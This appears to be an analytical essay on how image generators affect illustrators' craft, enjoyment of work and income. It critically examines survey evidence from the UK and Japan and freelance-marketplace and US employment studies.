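Many illustrators already rely partly on other jobs, so commissions account for only some of their drawing. A few might draw more, and more happily, if they had a better-paid job with shorter hours. Scripter considers only paid work and does not address this possibility. Researchers could test it by following illustrators who leave the trade and recording how much they still draw. Until then, the claim that people need paid work to draw well is plausible for those who aim at a high standard and weak for those who draw mainly for enjoyment.

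### What illustrators still do when a program makes the picture

*The Nature and Art of Workmanship*, a 1968 book by the wood turner and carver David Pye, offers a way to describe what an image generator changes. Pye used the term "workmanship of risk" for work in which the quality of the result depends on the maker's "judgment, dexterity, and care" throughout, as quoted on the woodworker's blog Black Dog's Woodshop, so one slip can spoil the piece. He contrasted this with the workmanship of certainty, in which the maker fixes the result before production begins, as in a fully automated factory. According to Mortise & Tenon's *A Slice of Pye*, he identified craftsmanship with the workmanship of risk. He also separated design, which words and drawings can convey, from workmanship, which they can't.

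Inking a drawing with a brush is clearly workmanship of risk, but using an image generator fits neither of Pye's categories. The user can't predict the picture exactly, so it isn't workmanship of certainty. But the user's hand and care have no effect while the program runs, and the user can discard a bad result and try again for a few cents. That is more like buying lottery tickets than carving a chair. If Pye is right about design, a written instruction can contain only the design, and the program supplies all the workmanship.

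Illustrators' tools have changed many times before, and an illustrator who works in Photoshop can already undo a mistake with one keystroke. Pye expected this kind of difficulty. Mortise & Tenon's *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job* quotes his view that pure workmanship of risk has "hardly ever been known", because makers have long used templates and jigs. He saw many degrees between risk and certainty, and Photoshop moved illustrators some way towards certainty years ago. That change had drawbacks too. Sennett quotes an architect, Elliot Felix, who thinks that designers consider each action less carefully on a screen because they can erase it instantly. But an illustrator using Photoshop still decides where each line goes, whereas a generator places all the lines at once.

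The science-fiction author Ted Chiang (2024) makes a similar point in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* by counting choices. He estimates that a 10,000-word story involves roughly 10,000 choices and a 100-word prompt about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them. Chiang thinks the same is true of painting, although the choices are harder to count. He rejects the idea that large choices, such as having a knight fight a dragon, matter more than small ones. On his view, an illustrator who only describes a picture to a program gives up most of the decisions involved in making it.

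The journalist Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied that art doesn't require many choices. A famous Dada collage consisted of strips of paper pasted where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at printing stones, and critics once mocked the Impressionists for putting too little effort into their paintings. Wong is right that counting choices is a poor way to define art, but the argument about illustrators doesn't need a definition of art. A picture made in ten minutes may be art, and its maker may still have been less absorbed and learned less than someone who worked on a picture for 20 hours. Wong also says that when the Jacquard loom, a weaving machine controlled by punched cards that could make beautiful cloth, put weavers out of work, their loss mattered whether or not their weaving counted as art.

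Directing a generator could be a craft in its own right. Sennett counts conductors as craftsmen, though they don't play the instruments. Pye's definition of craftsmanship allowed "any kind of technique or apparatus", according to Mortise & Tenon's *Craftsmanship*. Chiang himself gives the best example, the film director Bennett Miller, who made more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang accepts that someone who controls a picture so closely could deserve to be called an artist.

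Chiang doubts that companies want to serve people like Miller, who reported that later versions of DALL-E did not give him comparable results. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that a tool useful to artists must offer many separate ways to control the result and have predictable effects. He thought generators met neither condition. Software has since come closer to both, now that users can edit by region and by sketch, and a patient user has more control than Miller had.

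Whether illustrators can exercise that control depends on how much time their clients pay for. Miller made about 5,000 images for each one he exhibited. Looking at 5,000 images for five seconds each takes almost seven hours, nearly all the time available for a book cover commissioned as eight hours' work. A publisher that adopts a generator to save money is unlikely to pay for a search like that. Chiang repeats the philosopher Tobias Rees's remark that the electric guitar was not a way to play the guitar faster. Musicians took it up for its sound, and still had to practise for years. Clients mostly want generators for speed, so even if directing a generator can be a craft, few commissions may leave time for it.

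Scripter is more hopeful. He describes an "achievement swap", in which automating one task gives people time for another that is just as demanding. An economist told him that statistics software had replaced difficult, tedious calculation, and that economists now spent the time building better models, which they enjoyed more. An illustrator might likewise spend less time rendering foliage and more on composition and story, which would be an improvement for people who always found foliage boring.

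How much an illustrator loses by using AI depends on whether they keep the interesting tasks. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish between people who supervise a machine, people who maintain it and people who follow its orders. An illustrator who plans a picture and uses a generator to colour it is a supervisor, and can still be proud of most of the design. An illustrator who corrects the hands on a publisher's generated cover contributed neither the idea nor most of the drawing. Scripter agrees that workers who become subservient to AI lose something important, though he would call it autonomy rather than achievement.

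### A loss that wage statistics do not record

Economists call the lower pay that people accept for pleasant work, or the higher pay they want for unpleasant work, a compensating differential. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that butchers earned more than most other tradesmen, and attributed this to the nastiness of the trade. Economists can use the idea to put a price on a loss of enjoyment.

Suppose an artist at a game studio earns £28,000 a year for drawing and would need £35,000 to take a duller job that is otherwise the same. Drawing is then worth £7,000 a year to her. The studio brings in an image generator, and she now spends her days writing instructions, choosing between results and repairing them, which she finds as dull as the other job. She still earns £28,000, but her old job was worth as much to her as a dull one paying £35,000, so she is £7,000 a year, or 20%, worse off.

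| What happens | Her pay | Change in recorded pay | Change by her own valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps drawing | £28,000 | none | none |
| The drawing goes and she stays | £28,000 | none | £7,000 worse off |
| Half the drawing goes and she stays | £28,000 | none | £3,500 worse off |
| The drawing goes and she takes a dull job elsewhere | £33,000 | up 18% | £2,000 worse off |
| The drawing goes and the studio compensates her | £35,000 | up 25% | none |

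She would have turned down the dull job at £33,000 while she could draw for a living, but once the drawing has gone she is right to accept it. Official figures would record an 18% pay rise, even though she is £2,000 a year worse off after counting what drawing was worth to her.

Wage statistics miss the loss when illustrators no longer make pictures themselves, because they record pay, hours and occupation, none of which need change when the content of a job does. Comparing wages between occupations doesn't measure the loss either. Suppose illustrators earn £28,000 and dull jobs open to the same people pay £31,000. The £3,000 gap reflects the preferences of people who were nearly indifferent between drawing and office work. An artist who cared much more about drawing would have given up more pay, but never had to.

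If the studio's job becomes duller and artists have somewhere better to go, fewer people should want it at £28,000, and the studio should have to offer more, which would make up for part of the loss. But if every studio adopts a generator at about the same time, and illustrators who have lost commissions apply for the same posts, the studio can probably fill them at the old wage.

The studio may also gain less than the artist loses. If her work is worth roughly what she earns, a tool that raises her output by 20% brings the studio an extra £5,600 a year, against her loss of £7,000. The gain equals the loss at 25%, which is within the range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for most workplace experiments. The studio will want the tool at any of these rates, because it doesn't have to compensate her for her boredom unless she can credibly threaten to leave.

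The £35,000 is the weak point of this calculation, because an artist can name any figure in a survey without having to act on it, and people get used to duller work. Researchers would learn more from the job offers that artists refuse, or from asking them to choose between jobs that differ in both pay and tasks. The effect could also be positive, depending on which tasks the generator takes over. If it took over only work the artist disliked, such as cutting figures out of their backgrounds, she would gain, and that gain would not show up in wage statistics either.

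### What buyers owe artists, and what untrained people gain

Someone may accept all of this and still object that buyers have no duty to provide enjoyable work. Publishers buy covers to sell books, and few readers would pay more for a novel so that its illustrator could enjoy making the cover. In an interview for *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), Chiang compared using ChatGPT for student essays to "bringing a forklift into the weight room". Students write essays for the exercise, but a publisher needs the finished cover, so using a generative tool is sensible.

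This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a publisher wrongs an illustrator by using a generator, but the illustrator may still have suffered a real loss, as miniature painters did when customers turned to photography. That loss matters to a government deciding how much to spend on the arts, or to a union negotiating over which tasks a studio may automate. An employer also has more responsibility than a one-time client for whether illustrators find their work satisfying, because it chooses what its staff do all day. Morris admitted that making work attractive would require sacrifices, but he thought people who no longer feared poverty would willingly give up some time and comfort for it. This is a hope about what people would choose, and it gives nobody a claim on today's buyers.

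Besides saving money, untrained people gain a means of expression. Scripter uses the term "achievement spread" for cases where automating one part of a task lets less skilled people achieve more of what the task is for. His example is a rural doctor who can save more patients because a program helps with diagnosis. A parent who writes stories but can't draw may be in a similar position, since the generator supplies pictures that serve the story.

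Scripter expects achievement to spread when the rest of the task stays challenging and when one person's success doesn't reduce another's. Medicine meets both conditions, but illustration meets them less well, because books compete for readers' attention and typing one sentence to get a finished picture is not very challenging. Scripter concedes that a healer who cured people with a touch of her finger would hardly achieve anything, however much good she did.

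Chiang doubts that untrained users express much. He asked Erickson's audience to imagine a kiosk where someone types an idea for a book, and a librarian behind it finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. The customer hasn't written that book. This seems too harsh a description of everyone who uses an image generator. A parent who rejects thirty dragons before finding one that matches her son's description has expressed something, though less than she could have by drawing it.

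These small gains may well add up to more than artists lose. If a thousand people each value their new pictures at £10 a year, they gain £10,000 in total, compared with the studio artist's loss of £7,000. But they would have these pictures whether or not the studio replaced her drawing with a generator, so their gain is no reason for the studio to do it.

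## How much work illustrators say they have lost

Nobody keeps a central record of freelance commissions, so the most direct way to measure lost work is to ask illustrators. Trade bodies and a newspaper have surveyed artists in Britain and Japan several times since 2024. Depending on the survey, between 12% and 46% of respondents reported losing work or income to AI. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and in who chose to answer.

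### The British survey of 2026

The AOI's 2026 survey of illustrators across the UK received 549 answers. In the results, published that autumn, 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*, 2026). *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among those who had lost work, and that some had also taken on work redrawing or refining generated pictures.

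In the same survey, 31% of respondents had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% said clients wanted pictures sooner. The AOI concluded that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out", as quoted in The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. The 46% who had lost work may not include some illustrators who kept their clients by charging less. Between 46% and 77% of respondents had lost work, faced fee pressure or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

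Just over half of respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months. Of these, 22% had lost more than half of their illustration income, or a little over a tenth of all respondents. The falls in income are harder to interpret than the lost jobs because freelance incomes go up and down anyway. Even in a stable market, roughly half of freelancers might earn less than the year before, so the figure means little without the same figure for earlier years. It also includes people who hadn't knowingly lost any work to AI, since only 46% of all respondents had.

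Among survey respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half had lost £2,500 or more in 12 months. Four in ten had lost at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. At £800 a cover, £2,500 is about three covers and £10,000 is twelve or thirteen. The average loss in this group would be about £3,400 even if everyone had lost only the minimum for their band and those below £2,500 had lost nothing.

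Those are large sums for a badly paid trade, but they come from a small group. In a sample of 549, 46% is about 253 people. If all of them could estimate their losses, around 60 had lost £10,000 or more, and if only half could, around 30 had. The people able to give a figure may also have lost more than the rest, because it is easier to put a figure on losing regular work to a generator, such as a £400 monthly column, than on getting fewer enquiries.

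### Who lost the most work

Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure of 46% implies that about 42% of respondents, or roughly 230 people, placed themselves in a marginalised group and about 320 did not. With groups of that size, a gap of 24 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

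The reason for the gap is less clear. In QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*, researchers at Queen Mary University of London found a similar pattern among UK creative workers. Women reported more harm from generative AI than men did, and freelancers and self-employed people were worse affected than others. Marginalised illustrators may depend more on small clients with low budgets, who have the most to gain from a free picture. They may also have less bargaining power when a client says it could generate the picture itself. Or marginalised illustrators who hadn't lost work may have been less likely to fill in the form. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations without information on each person's clients, experience and type of work.

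### Why other surveys give different figures

An early British figure comes from the Society of Authors, a trade union for writers, illustrators and translators. It ran its survey throughout January 2024 and invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*. It received 787 responses. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* lists novelists, poets, scriptwriters, journalists and translators among the respondents, so the results for illustrators rest on far fewer than 787 answers. If 150 illustrators responded, for example, chance alone could move a result by about seven percentage points either way.

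80 Level's *A third of translators, a quarter of illustrators have lost their jobs* reports that 26% of the illustrators surveyed said they had lost work to AI, and about a third reported lower income. The headline overstates the results, because the question was about losing work, which could mean a single commission. More illustrators reported lower income than lost work, which fits the argument that clients can use the threat of a generator to push fees down. Only 12% of the illustrators had used generative AI themselves, compared with 37% of the translators.

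The Japanese figures are lower. The Freelance League of Japan ran an online survey in October 2025 and published the results in January 2026. About 12% of the 24,991 respondents had lost income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Of all respondents, 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. These two groups add up to 12%, so that figure apparently excludes anyone who lost less than 10%. The sample is also broader than the AOI's. According to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*, 54.2% were illustrators, 15% manga artists and 2.2% animators, and more than a quarter did work that doesn't involve drawing.

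In March and April 2026, the business newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 creators, including illustrators and makers of webtoons, comics designed to be read on a phone. According to Asia Economy's *AI Impact*, 22% said they had lost income to generative AI over the past year, 9% had gained income and 49% saw no change. A fifth of those who lost income said their sales had at least halved, but that is only about 13 people, too few to support firm conclusions. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan’s Manga Artists and Illustrators* applies the survey's findings to all of the country's manga artists and illustrators, which is a broad conclusion to draw from about 300 responses.

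| Survey | When | Who answered | Result | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, UK | January 2024 | 787 writers, translators and illustrators | 26% of illustrators | Lost work to AI |
| Freelance League of Japan | October 2025 | 24,991 creative workers, just over half of them illustrators | 12% | Lost income to AI in the past year |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, Japan | March–April 2026 | About 300 visual creators | 22% | Lost income to AI in the past year |
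| AOI, UK | 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% | Lost work to a client's use of AI |

The British surveys asked about lost work and the Japanese ones about lost income, so the table doesn't show that British illustrators are four times as badly off as Japanese ones. Suppose an illustrator earns £21,000 a year from 30 commissions at £700 each. If she loses one commission to a generator, she would count towards the AOI's 46%, but not the Japanese 12%, because her income has fallen by only 3%. Another illustrator who lost five commissions to AI, worth £3,500, would also have lost work, but his income would rise if a new publisher paid him £4,000.

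The Japanese questions covered the past year, while the AOI's question about lost work, as the press reported it, had no time limit. An illustrator who lost one job to AI in 2023 and none since would still answer yes to the AOI's question in 2026. Among a fixed group of people, the share who have ever lost work cannot fall, even if fewer of them lose work each year.

The share of illustrators in the AOI's figures who had lost work rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026, but the two samples are different, so the rise does not show that about a fifth of previously unaffected illustrators (14 of every 68) lost work within a year. 新京报 mentions that the AOI's report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and the 32% may come from there. The joint campaign report *Brave New World?* used similar data, and Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* describes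 its finding as nearly a third of illustrators "losing commissions or having projects cancelled". If the question changed between the two years, the wording could explain part of the rise.

The result also depends on who answers the survey. If 20% of the 2026 respondents had considered themselves marginalised, instead of about 42%, and each group had still lost work at the same rate, the overall share who had lost work would have been 41%.

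Even so, more illustrators probably lost work in 2026 than in 2025, because image generators became much better at making revisions and keeping characters consistent over that period. The survey is weaker evidence of how large the increase was.

### How much self-selection could change the 46%

The AOI put its form online and illustrators decided for themselves whether to fill it in, so the 549 respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the 46% would be accurate to within about four percentage points, since statisticians can work out how far chance is likely to throw off a random sample's result.

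The Association of Illustrators said in its survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, that it wanted evidence for reports, campaigning and talks with the government, and that more answers would make the evidence stronger. It also asked people to share the form with agents, teachers, graduates and creative networks. Before the first question, it listed ways AI was already affecting illustrators, including lower fees and shorter deadlines. Illustrators who had just lost a client to Midjourney had more reason to respond than those with plenty of work.

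A survey could overstate how many illustrators have lost work to AI if those who have are more likely to respond. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 illustrators (30%) have lost work. If one in five of them responds, but only one in ten of the other 700 does, the survey gets 60 answers from people who have lost work and 70 from people who haven't. The result would be 46%, about one and a half times the real share, even though every respondent told the truth.

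In general, if a share *p* of illustrators have lost work and they are *r* times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey will show *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 2, this is 0.6 / 1.3. Running the formula backwards gives the true share that would produce a result of 46%:

| How likely people who had lost work were to answer, compared with the rest | True share who had lost work |
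|---|---|
| Half as likely | 63% |
| Equally likely | 46% |
| One and a half times as likely | 36% |
| Twice as likely | 30% |
| Three times as likely | 22% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real value of *r*. The AOI tried to keep it near 1 by inviting answers from illustrators whom AI had affected "directly, indirectly, or not at all". It could also be below 1, because illustrators who lost most of their commissions may have left the trade and may no longer read messages from an illustrators' association. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of creators had decided to stop or were thinking about closing down, and next year's survey is likely to miss some of them. But a campaign survey on a subject that angers people probably attracts more of those with a grievance, so the true share is more likely to be below 46% than above it.

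Self-selection could even explain the whole rise since 2025. If the true share had been 30% in both years, getting 32% would require people who had lost work to be 1.1 times as likely to answer as others, and getting 46% would require them to be twice as likely. That probably didn't happen, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

The Freelance League's 24,991 responses reduce chance error to less than half a percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias that would arise if worried people were more likely to respond. Most respondents were worried, with 88.6% considering generative AI a threat to their livelihood. However, seven out of eight didn't report that AI had cut their income by a tenth or more, so they don't seem to have used the survey simply to register a protest. The Queen Mary researchers also found that creative workers expected worse effects from AI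 in future than they had experienced so far.

The Association of Photographers surveyed its own members, so it knows how many did not reply. About 600 of some 3,000 replied, and 58% of those, or about 350 photographers, said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The share for the whole membership would be 12% if none of the members who didn't reply had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Both extremes are very unlikely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the members who didn't reply or some other information about them. The same range can't be calculated for the AOI's open form because nobody knows how many illustrators saw the link.

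The photographers also reported that their income had risen by 10% over the year, although their commissions had fallen. Perhaps they were doing fewer but better-paid jobs, or those with failing businesses didn't reply. Even if many people in a group have lost work, the group as a whole isn't necessarily earning less.

### What illustrators can know about the cause

Illustrators sometimes know for certain that they lost a job to a generator, because the client tells them or they see a generated picture where theirs used to appear. More often a client just stops writing. An illustrator who blames AI for that may be wrong, since the client may have closed or found somebody cheaper. Illustrators can just as easily miss losses that AI did cause. A self-published author who would have ordered a cover in 2021 and now generates one never contacts an illustrator, so no illustrator can report the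 loss.

In its report, the AOI called AI a serious cause of lost income for some illustrators but warned against blaming it for all of the trade's difficulties, pointing also to the weak economy and to creative budgets that had been shrinking for years. Because the report was meant for campaigning, this caveat makes its other findings more believable. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) quotes the AOI's list of problems as "lost commissions, tighter budgets, changing briefs and pressure on the way they work", though budgets can tighten for reasons other than AI. One illustrator told Creative Boom that agencies had lost contracts, publications had closed, and digital magazines had moved to quick social media content that didn't suit her style.

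An illustrator can lose income for several reasons at once. Suppose one illustrator's income falls from £24,000 to £18,000. A magazine that paid her £2,400 a year has closed, a newspaper has cut her fees by £1,200, and a small publisher that spent £2,400 a year with her now uses a generator. She can truthfully say that she has lost work to AI and that her income has fallen by a quarter. AI accounts for 40% of the fall, but a reader who sees only those two statements may well attribute all of it to AI.

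The Nikkei survey asked people who had lost income to AI how it had happened, and they could choose more than one reason. The most common answer, at 40%, was that companies and other clients had cut orders because they were using AI instead, while 24% named competitors who used AI. Work lost to those competitors stays within the trade, unlike work that clients do themselves with AI. An illustrator in their forties told Nikkei that AI could do a four-hour task in less than a tenth of the time, and that companies were already using it for generic icons and simple designs. If the 40% refers only to those who had lost income, about 9% of all the creators had lost income because clients replaced them. This figure is much closer than the AOI's 46% to what people usually mean by replacement, but it leaves out anyone who lost a client and made up the money elsewhere.

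Open surveys like these are good evidence that a problem exists and of the forms it takes. About 250 British illustrators report losing work because a client used AI, whether or not they are typical of the profession. The surveys also include freelancers, whom payroll statistics miss. However, the surveys can't show what proportion of all illustrators have lost work, or how much illustrators would have earned without image generators.

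A better survey could answer some of this by choosing illustrators at random from a list such as agencies' books or tax records, following up with those who didn't reply, and asking the same people every year how many commissions they had and what each one paid. It would still be hard to establish why a commission was lost, since often only the client knows, and all of these surveys questioned artists, not clients.

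## What job postings and employment statistics show

Illustrators can report the commissions they have lost, but they can't know how many they would have had without image generators. Economists estimate that number by making comparisons, often using records from freelance marketplaces, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Two studies of these marketplaces found that design work shrank soon after the first generators came out. Statistics on artists' pay and on salaried designers show smaller changes, or none.

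### Comparing design work with other work

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes difference-in-differences as a common method in studies of online freelancing. The method subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose weekly design postings on a marketplace fell from 100 to 75 after image generators arrived. Some of that drop may have happened because clients were cutting back on everything, so an economist also looks at work that image generators can't do, such as data entry, where postings fell from 100 to 90. If design would also have lost 10 postings without generators, then generators account for the other 15.

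Published studies usually give this result as a percentage, which looks slightly larger. There were 75 design jobs instead of the 90 there would have been without generators, a fall of 17%.

Comparing design jobs with data entry jobs gives an accurate estimate of the effect of generators only if both would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If design jobs fell from 100 to 75 but would have fallen to 80 anyway, generators removed only 5. If one large new client had kept data entry at 100 jobs, the estimate would wrongly include all 25 lost design jobs. Researchers can check whether the two kinds of work changed together before generators arrived, but this doesn't show whether something else affected design at the same time as generators.

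### Design and 3D jobs on one marketplace

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analysed 1,386,642 job postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large international marketplace that they do not name. A program sorted the postings into categories by the skills clients asked for, and the researchers compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio services and video services, which they class as "manual-intensive" work. They measured changes from 20 July 2022, the earliest public release date among DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

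Over the following year, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to postings for manual work. Graphic design alone fell by about 18% and 3D modelling by 16%. Demirci and colleagues also reported a 17% fall in the version they published in *Management Science* in 2025.

Some summaries give 13% instead. The researchers get that figure when they end the analysis in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected the results, and they attribute the larger figure for the whole year to people adopting the generators gradually. Zhu (2024), in *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?*, also reported 13%, but from a set of more than 1.7 million postings, so her figure may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

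The researchers repeated the calculation with three other statistical methods, which gave estimated falls of 10% to 16% over the whole year. One of them showed a fall of only about 3% for 3D modelling, too small to distinguish from zero. All four methods showed a clear fall in graphic design.

The choice of comparison work matters more than the method. The paper's table of averages is detailed enough to rebuild the 17%, and to see what happens if design and 3D work are compared with each manual category separately:

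| Comparison work | Estimated fall in design and 3D postings |
|---|---|
| Data entry only | 9% |
| Video services only | 18% |
| Audio services only | 24% |
| All three, as in the study | 17% |

Design postings fell more than postings in any of the three comparison categories, which supports the study's conclusion. But with so few categories, the size of the fall is uncertain. Video is also an awkward comparison because demand for it seems to have been growing for unrelated reasons, which makes the fall in design look bigger than it was. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork's video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025.

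The same table also gives each category's share of all postings on the site, and these shares show a smaller relative decline. Design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of postings to 30.2%, while manual work rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Both groups gained share because the shares of writing and coding fell. Measured by total postings, design and 3D jobs fell by only about 1% relative to manual jobs.

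The gap between 1% and 17% probably arises because the researchers' main model treats each country's weekly count as one observation. A small country with a few postings a week counts as much as the United States, so the 17% describes the typical country and the 1% describes the site as a whole. For writing jobs after ChatGPT, the two approaches give similar figures, about 28% and 30%, so the evidence that this marketplace lost writing work is stronger than the evidence that it lost picture work.

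Besides image generators, the collapse of the NFT market may also have reduced demand for pictures in 2022. NFTs are digital tokens that record who owns an item such as a picture, and during the craze for them in 2021, some sellers hired illustrators and 3D artists to make the pictures. Demirci and colleagues left out the blockchain and cryptocurrency categories because of that industry's downturn, but clients could easily have posted jobs for NFT pictures under graphic design. The researchers found no sign that demand for design and manual work had been diverging before July 2022, so the NFT collapse is a possible contributor but probably not the whole explanation.

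Postings also overstate the amount of paid work, because clients on this site awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted. If the clients who turned to generators were mostly those who never hired anyone, freelancers lost less paid work than the drop in postings suggests.

### Individual freelancers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the public work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers rather than job postings. They compared freelancers who sold design, image editing and art with those in occupations that image generators affected less. They estimated the effect of image generators separately from that of ChatGPT, and left writers out of the image comparison.

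After the image generators came out, the affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. Their chance of getting any job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points, which is a drop of about 6% because on average only 24% of the freelancers in this comparison started a job in any month. Average earnings were about $230 a month, so a 5.2% loss comes to about $12. Most of these people can't have been living on Upwork work alone.

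The study could understate these losses. Hui and colleagues start counting in April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, but Demirci and colleagues date the first public release to July, so few clients could have replaced anyone in the first few months. Hui and colleagues also saw only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their data leave out anyone who had closed an account by then. On the other hand, the study could overstate how much work freelancers lost overall, because some who lost jobs on Upwork may have found work elsewhere, which the data wouldn't show.

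Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that the losses were still growing six to eight months after the generators' release. It suggests that early effects appear sooner on a freelance site than in ordinary employment, because a salaried job combines many tasks and its contract changes slowly.

Hui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that freelancers doing image work lost more if they had earned more on Upwork before, had taken jobs that required more skill, or had a higher success rate. Three other measures of quality (the number of past jobs, a "Top Rated" badge and the hourly rate) made no clear difference.

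The study's text overstates how much more income freelancers with higher past earnings lost. It gives a further 3.3% fall in monthly income for each 1% of extra past earnings, but the study measures both on a roughly logarithmic scale, so its table implies a further fall of about 0.03%. By the same table, a freelancer with $100 of past earnings lost almost nothing, one with $1,000 lost about 8% of monthly income, and one with $10,000 lost about 14%. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), the press release for the study, makes the same mistake for writing jobs, giving a fall of 1.7% for each 1%.

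Even at the correct size, the result conflicts with the expectation that beginners suffer most. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI themselves, and that stronger ones didn't cut their higher prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. A simpler reason may also be that freelancers who rarely won jobs before 2022 had little to lose. The study can't show how well-known illustrators with agents have fared, since they may never have had Upwork accounts, so its top freelancers don't represent the top of the illustration trade.

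According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues sorted Upwork jobs by skill in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) and found no loss for image work, presumably because the image generators of the time were so limited. Their study and the one that did find a loss grouped the work differently and measured different things. The effect is probably modest, since it appeared in one study but not the other.

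### Freelance work since 2023

Both main studies end by the summer of 2023, so they are evidence about the first year of image generators. The tools still garbled lettering and couldn't keep a character consistent from one picture to the next, and clients had barely tried them.

More recent evidence comes from Chin and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Upwork and used Upwork's own records. They report each category's share of all postings on the site in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

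| Type of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change relative to the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | down 11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | down 1% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | down 12% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | up 16% |

Illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 percentage points in their share of postings, but illustration started from a far smaller share, so its proportional loss was much larger. This fits how people use ChatGPT, where illustration is much more common than on Upwork and graphic design much less common. Across 63 kinds of work, Chin and colleagues found that those more common in ChatGPT than on Upwork tended to lose share of postings, though 20 didn't follow the pattern.

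Shares don't measure how many jobs there were. If the total number of postings on Upwork grew by 13% over the year, illustrators had about as many to bid for as before. If the total fell by 10%, they had about 20% fewer. Chin and colleagues don't give the total, and they say their comparison can't identify what ChatGPT caused. Both companies have an interest in the findings, since OpenAI sells a generator and Upwork sells access to freelancers.

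The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports a similar split. Freelance postings fell by around 24% in areas where ChatGPT can largely do the work, compared with other areas, but rose in more creative text and video production. The study concerns chatbots, so it provides little direct evidence about drawing, but it suggests that "creative" is too broad a category to be very useful here.

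*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is a study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of whom worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing work. One of them, a 25-year-old student who does graphic design and video editing, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Eleven people are too few to generalize from, but the student's account fits a market where the cheapest jobs disappear first.

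### Artists in the official US figures

Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University, studied artists as a whole in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, a 2025 working paper that the *Journal of Cultural Economics* published in 2026. The paper uses US data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more exposed to generative AI with those that are less exposed. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, not the share of jobs lost. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, and dancers 0.04, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

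The results differ for pay, jobs and hours:

- Earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't collapse. The estimates are near zero or slightly positive, and too uncertain to rule out either a small rise or a small fall.
- Employment grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023, but this depends on how Makridis sets up the calculation.
- Total hours worked rose more clearly, beginning in 2022 and staying up through 2024.

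In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he suggests that the extra hours may reflect more rounds of experiment and revision for the same pay. He also warns that his results don't rule out a risk of displacement, since employers and clients can cut hiring and contracts before pay changes.

The extra hours are hard to attribute to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. They come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which interviews people throughout the year, so nearly all of the 2022 answers are older than ChatGPT. The pandemic is another possible cause. Theatres and concert halls closed in 2020 and reopened gradually, and their performers have low exposure scores. As performers went back to work, employment in low-exposure occupations would have grown quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, which could make the highly exposed occupations look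 weak by comparison.

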